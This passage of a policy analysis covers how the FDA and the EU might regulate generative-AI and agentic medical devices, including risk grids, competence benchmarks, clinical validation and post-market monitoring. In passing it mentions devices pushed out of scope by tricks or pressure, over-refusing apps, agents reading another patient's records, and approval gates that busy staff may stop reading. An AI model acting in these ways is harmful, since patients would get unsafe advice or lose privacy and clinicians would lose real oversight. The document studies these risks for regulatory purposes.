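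AIM-NASH's influence is harder to rate. The pathologist's review should reduce it, but a pathologist who disagrees with the model by one point can't change the score. A regulator that looked only at the words "aid to a pathologist" would therefore have rated the influence too low. It is safer to rate influence by how often the human decision would differ from the model's output and what happens when it does.

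The matrix also can't determine how many errors are acceptable. It would give IDx-DR a fairly high rating, but FDA had to judge whether 13% was too many cases to miss, given the disease, the yearly screening and the care patients would otherwise receive.

These cases are also a biased sample, because refused and withdrawn contexts of use are seldom public. FDA points companies to a public list of biomarker submissions that it has accepted into its qualification programme. A context of use can change during qualification, according to slides from the Forum for Collaborative Research. A company may therefore drop an ambitious claim long before the final decision. PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposed the liver scores in its title as a "surrogate endpoint", a measure that stands in for whether patients live longer or feel better. FDA's announcement describes a more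 modest role, helping pathologists to score biopsies.

The sponsor of Drug A could learn from these records what a successful application looks like, but much less about how weak the evidence can be before a regulator rejects the application.

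## Can a general-purpose model be judged credible without a fixed task?

UpDoc's language model only handles the conversation with patients, while a fixed rule sets their insulin dose. A company could give patients a general-purpose model and let them ask it anything about their diabetes. The company would then struggle with the first two steps of a credibility assessment, because nobody could list in advance all the questions the model would help answer.

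### Why the context of use is hard to write down

Drug A's model uses the same set of variables for every participant and sorts people into two groups. A language model accepts any text, so testers can try only a tiny share of what users might type. DHInsights describes the regulator's problem as proving that enough of an almost infinite number of outcomes will be safe and effective.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it builds its reply piece by piece, usually picking at random among the likelier continuations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question 2% of the time. A tester who asks it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only safe answers, and would need to ask 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one. A developer can remove most of this variation by making the model always pick the likeliest continuation, but a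 patient who phrases the question differently may still get a different answer.

The model's role can also change within one conversation. A patient might ask what a blood pressure tablet does, then mention feeling dizzy, and a few messages later the model might tell the patient to skip tonight's dose. A context of use written for general drug information would not cover that last answer, because it directs treatment.

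### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA's device centre took up these problems on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the data they receive to create new content, such as text or images. The discussion paper has 26 questions for the public, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

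FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and that it doesn't set out what evidence companies should submit. FDA also leaves open whether its existing legal powers would allow the approaches the paper describes.

Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Companies may learn FDA's views sooner from its decisions on individual products. For example, the first change control plans appeared around 2020, before Congress had provided for them.

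The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency still planned to develop a policy.

### Activity and consequence

FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The activity scale runs from providing information that doesn't direct anyone, to providing information that directs action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The consequence scale rates the harm that could result if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The examples below are FDA's, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

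| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

FDA would consider the substance of an output as well as its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can direct action without using words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA would also consider how realistic conversations develop. If chats about blood pressure tablets often end with advice to skip a dose, the company couldn't describe its product as merely informative.

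For devices that tell people whether to seek care, FDA is considering two kinds of error: failing to send people who need care, and sending people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain use a chatbot, and 50 of them are having a heart attack. If the chatbot sends everyone to hospital, it misses no heart attacks, but it also sends the 950 people who aren't having one, and people who have had a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

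This grid resembles the matrix in FDA's 2025 draft for drug companies, but it is less clear about who might catch a mistake. FDA is considering whether functions that patients use themselves carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics explains that such functions may move up the consequence scale. But an insulin overdose is equally harmful whether a patient or a nurse follows the bad advice, though the nurse is more likely to notice the mistake. In the 2025 draft, FDA kept that kind of safeguard out of the consequence rating, which seems the better method.

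The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes presuming that a tool is riskier because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that gives patients information to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair, but the activity scale already captures much of it. The Chamber also wants the consequence rating to take into account whether a qualified person reviews the output. That would count the reviewer twice, since a clinician's supervision already lowers the activity rating.

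The Chamber is more convincing when it asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because without them two manufacturers could place similar devices in different parts of the grid. It also worries that a small difference in rating could greatly change the requirements, so companies would design products around the boundaries. Covington adds that FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits with the three existing device classes.

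### Ten elements of competence

Since no test can cover every conversation, the FDA suggests assessing a device's competence, roughly as medical educators and licensing bodies assess doctors. The first part of this assessment is benchmarking, or running many tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

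| Element | What testers would look for |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device tells someone to get help, and whether it reassures people too readily |
| Staying within scope | Whether tricks, emotional pressure or long conversations push it outside its role, and whether it refuses proper requests |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
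| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, and patients who need special care |
| Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on an answer too early |
| Working with numbers | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Clear language, empathy, pressure on users, automation bias |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations |
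| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Acting over several steps | Planning within limits, noticing when a tool fails, and checking with a person before irreversible actions |

The company would test the finished device as people will use it, not just the foundation model, the general-purpose model it is built on. This makes sense because two companies could use the same foundation model very differently. One might give it current treatment guidelines and block questions about children, while the other does neither. Testers would learn little about either product from a score for the foundation model alone.

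The foundation model still matters because its developer may change it after the device is on sale. FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. It also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which developers would tell FDA about the origin of the training data, known failures, commitments about updates and similar details. Hall Render stresses that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", so they may not submit one.

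The FDA wants companies to set the test methods and pass marks in advance, and to use expert graders who are independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer. A model may have seen the answers to public benchmarks in training.

A language model could do the grading if it met the same standard of independence. Innolitics, which builds such testing systems for device makers, has promoted this idea since 2024. In its example, people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports, and a model trained on their grades grades the rest. This would save a lot of money, but the grader and the device could make the same mistake, such as relying on an outdated dose. People could check a random sample of the other 9,000 reports to see how often this happens.

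### Five ways to confirm performance in the clinic

FDA accepts that benchmarks may not fully predict how a device performs in real use. Bean and colleagues found such a gap when members of the public consulted chatbots. FDA therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The weaknesses in the last column are not from FDA.

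| Form | How it works | A weakness for a conversational device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | The device responds to real inputs from past patients | Past patients can't answer its follow-up questions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care | It can't show how people respond to the outputs |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the device | Actors may describe their symptoms more clearly than patients do |
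| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge real cases, sometimes without knowing which outputs came from the device | Clinicians may disagree with each other |
| Prospective study | The company follows people who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | The foundation model may change before the study ends |

FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. But for a chatbot that advises patients directly, such a study is probably the only way to fully measure what ordinary users do with its answers.

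If a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. The choice can determine whether a device passes. Suppose the device agrees with the panel in 85% of cases, and a median clinician does so in 80%. The device passes if it only has to match the clinician, but fails if it has to agree with the panel in 90% of cases. Either comparison could also hide a dangerous pattern, such as most of the device's mistakes occurring in emergencies.

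### Monitoring in exchange for certainty

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the company monitored the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for data drift.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a pre-launch study tests one version of the device in one population, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before the product earns anything. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted. These are good reasons to monitor but weaker reasons to test less, because monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached users.

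If a device gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of conversations, and 100,000 people each have one conversation with it in the first month, about 500 of them will get dangerous advice. If clinicians review 500 random conversations, they will find two or three dangerous ones on average, with an 8% chance of finding none. If the company instead starts with 2,000 people and has clinicians review every conversation, only about ten people will get dangerous advice before the problem becomes clear. Relying on review after release therefore seems reasonable for minor complaints or a small first release, but hard to justify when one wrong answer could kill someone.

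The Coalition for Health AI urged the FDA to strengthen surveillance after release while keeping rigorous review before it, according to Targeted News Service.

Someone also has to do the monitoring. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Developers have the best access to the system but also a commercial reason to overlook faults, so independent reviewers would still be useful. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in general, patients called for stronger reporting while device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

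### Agents

AI agents plan and carry out tasks with several steps, often using other software. An agent might read a patient's glucose record, calculate a new insulin dose, change the prescription and send the patient a message. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 82% of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated. The agent may notice and fix some mistakes, so a company would need to test whole tasks as well as single steps.

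An agent can also reach a correct result in an unsafe way. The agent might open another patient's record by mistake, find a similar glucose reading there, and arrive at the right dose. Testers who checked only the dose would miss the error.

For an agent, the context of use should include which records it can read and what it can change. An agent that can change prescriptions may harm a patient directly, while a chatbot that gives bad advice harms a patient only if someone follows it. A company can also use software to enforce limits on access much more reliably than it can predict every conversation.

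FDA's tenth element includes human approval before irreversible actions. Such approval is useful if requests are rare and the reviewer has time to read them. A nurse who has to approve 200 steps a day may soon approve them unread.

According to Covington, the FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents. Hall Render notes that device law may not cover agents for tasks such as care coordination, but could cover an agent that controls another medical device.

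### The EU's proposed ban in medicines manufacturing

The EU's draft Annex 22 avoids most of these difficulties by excluding generative models from critical uses. For those uses, it allows only models that don't keep learning in operation and that always give the same output for the same input. Companies could still use generative models for less critical work, with a qualified person responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

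The manufacturer of Drug B could use a language model to draft a staff newsletter, but not to decide whether a batch is fit for sale. A European company that had AI agents write drug specifications, as Purolea did, would probably break the rule.

Inspectors could enforce this ban easily, because they would only need to identify the type of model and the use. But consistent outputs aren't necessarily correct, and a camera system could pass the same underfilled vial every time. The ban would also rule out some fairly safe uses. For instance, a language model might read batch numbers from scanned labels, with a barcode check to catch its mistakes. The model's influence would be low, although the records it helped to produce would be critical.

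EMA has been reassessing the ban, but the annex was still a draft in October. If EMA drops the ban, inspectors will need another way to judge these models, and FDA's elements on consistency and scope would be a useful starting point.

### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separates duties on a general-purpose model, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, from duties on a system with an intended purpose. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to:

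- keep technical documentation
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce risks that could spread across society, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. None of these duties depends on a particular task, so a provider can meet them all without showing that its model is credible for any medical use.

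The Act's high-risk duties, including human oversight, apply to systems. A company that turns someone else's language model into a system for sorting emergency patients by urgency would have to meet these duties once they take effect, because that purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. The model's provider must give the company enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. FDA's proposed file for foundation models would be voluntary, and the information would go to FDA instead of the device maker.

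A hospital that used an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency patients could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. But a patient at home who asks the same chatbot about chest pain has no deployer duties under the Act, because this is personal use. If the chatbot's maker has not given it a medical purpose, the high-risk duties may not apply to anyone in the patient's case.

US law leaves a similar gap. In the discussion paper, the FDA writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such", only medical devices. Covington notes that the agency doesn't clarify which generative functions count as devices. Strict rules for medical products could therefore encourage companies to sell general chatbots with a disclaimer, even if patients use both in the same way.

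### Competence tests or a bounded task

Doctors get their licences without being tested on every patient they might meet. In *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues propose a similar path for medical AI. If general competence is enough for doctors, a model that passes equally broad tests might not need a narrow context of use.

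Exams work for doctors partly because success on some questions is good evidence of ability on others. A doctor who can treat a rare kidney disease can almost certainly convert grams to milligrams, and usually knows when to call a specialist. A language model's abilities may be less even. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), safety scores differed significantly between domains, and the average for privacy and impersonation was only 24.3%. The tests weren't medical, and current models may well do better than the older ones tested. But a company that wants to infer a model's untested abilities from its test results should have to show that the inference holds for its device.

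When a model has no fixed task, a broad test is weak evidence about any one task. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 300 conversations, 15 for each of 20 kinds of request, and finds no dangerous errors. By the earlier formula, the upper 95% limit on the dangerous error rate is 1% for this mix of requests but 18% for any one kind. To get a limit of 1% for every kind, the company would need 6,000 conversations, 300 of each kind, without a dangerous error.

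The overall score also depends on what people ask. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on routine questions and 60% of the time on emergencies. If 5% of the questions concern emergencies, it is right 97% of the time. On an out-of-hours phone line where 40% of the questions concern emergencies, it is right only 83% of the time. A regulator can't interpret the score without knowing where people will use the model.

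Doctors also work within limits. Hospitals decide which procedures each doctor may perform, and junior doctors work under supervision. A doctor's mistakes usually affect one patient at a time, while a faulty software update could give thousands of people the same bad advice in a day.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to avoid claims of general "competency" and test models on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care. When the task is bounded, a company can define what counts as an error and choose test cases that match the patients.

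But evidence can be meaningful beyond a bounded task. Patients will sometimes mention chest pain to an app designed only for insulin, and the app needs enough general competence to recognise an emergency and send them for help. An app that refuses too many questions may also drive patients to a general chatbot that nobody has tested for medical use.

FDA's proposal would still require a context of use, since the company would choose and weight the ten elements according to the device's purpose and risk. The context could be broader than the one for Drug A, such as "answering everyday questions from adults with type 2 diabetes". Broad competence tests and monitoring might be enough for questions about exercise or shoes. If the chatbot also advised on insulin doses, the company should have to test that task separately, with its own limit on dangerous errors, or leave the dose to a fixed rule,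 as UpDoc does.
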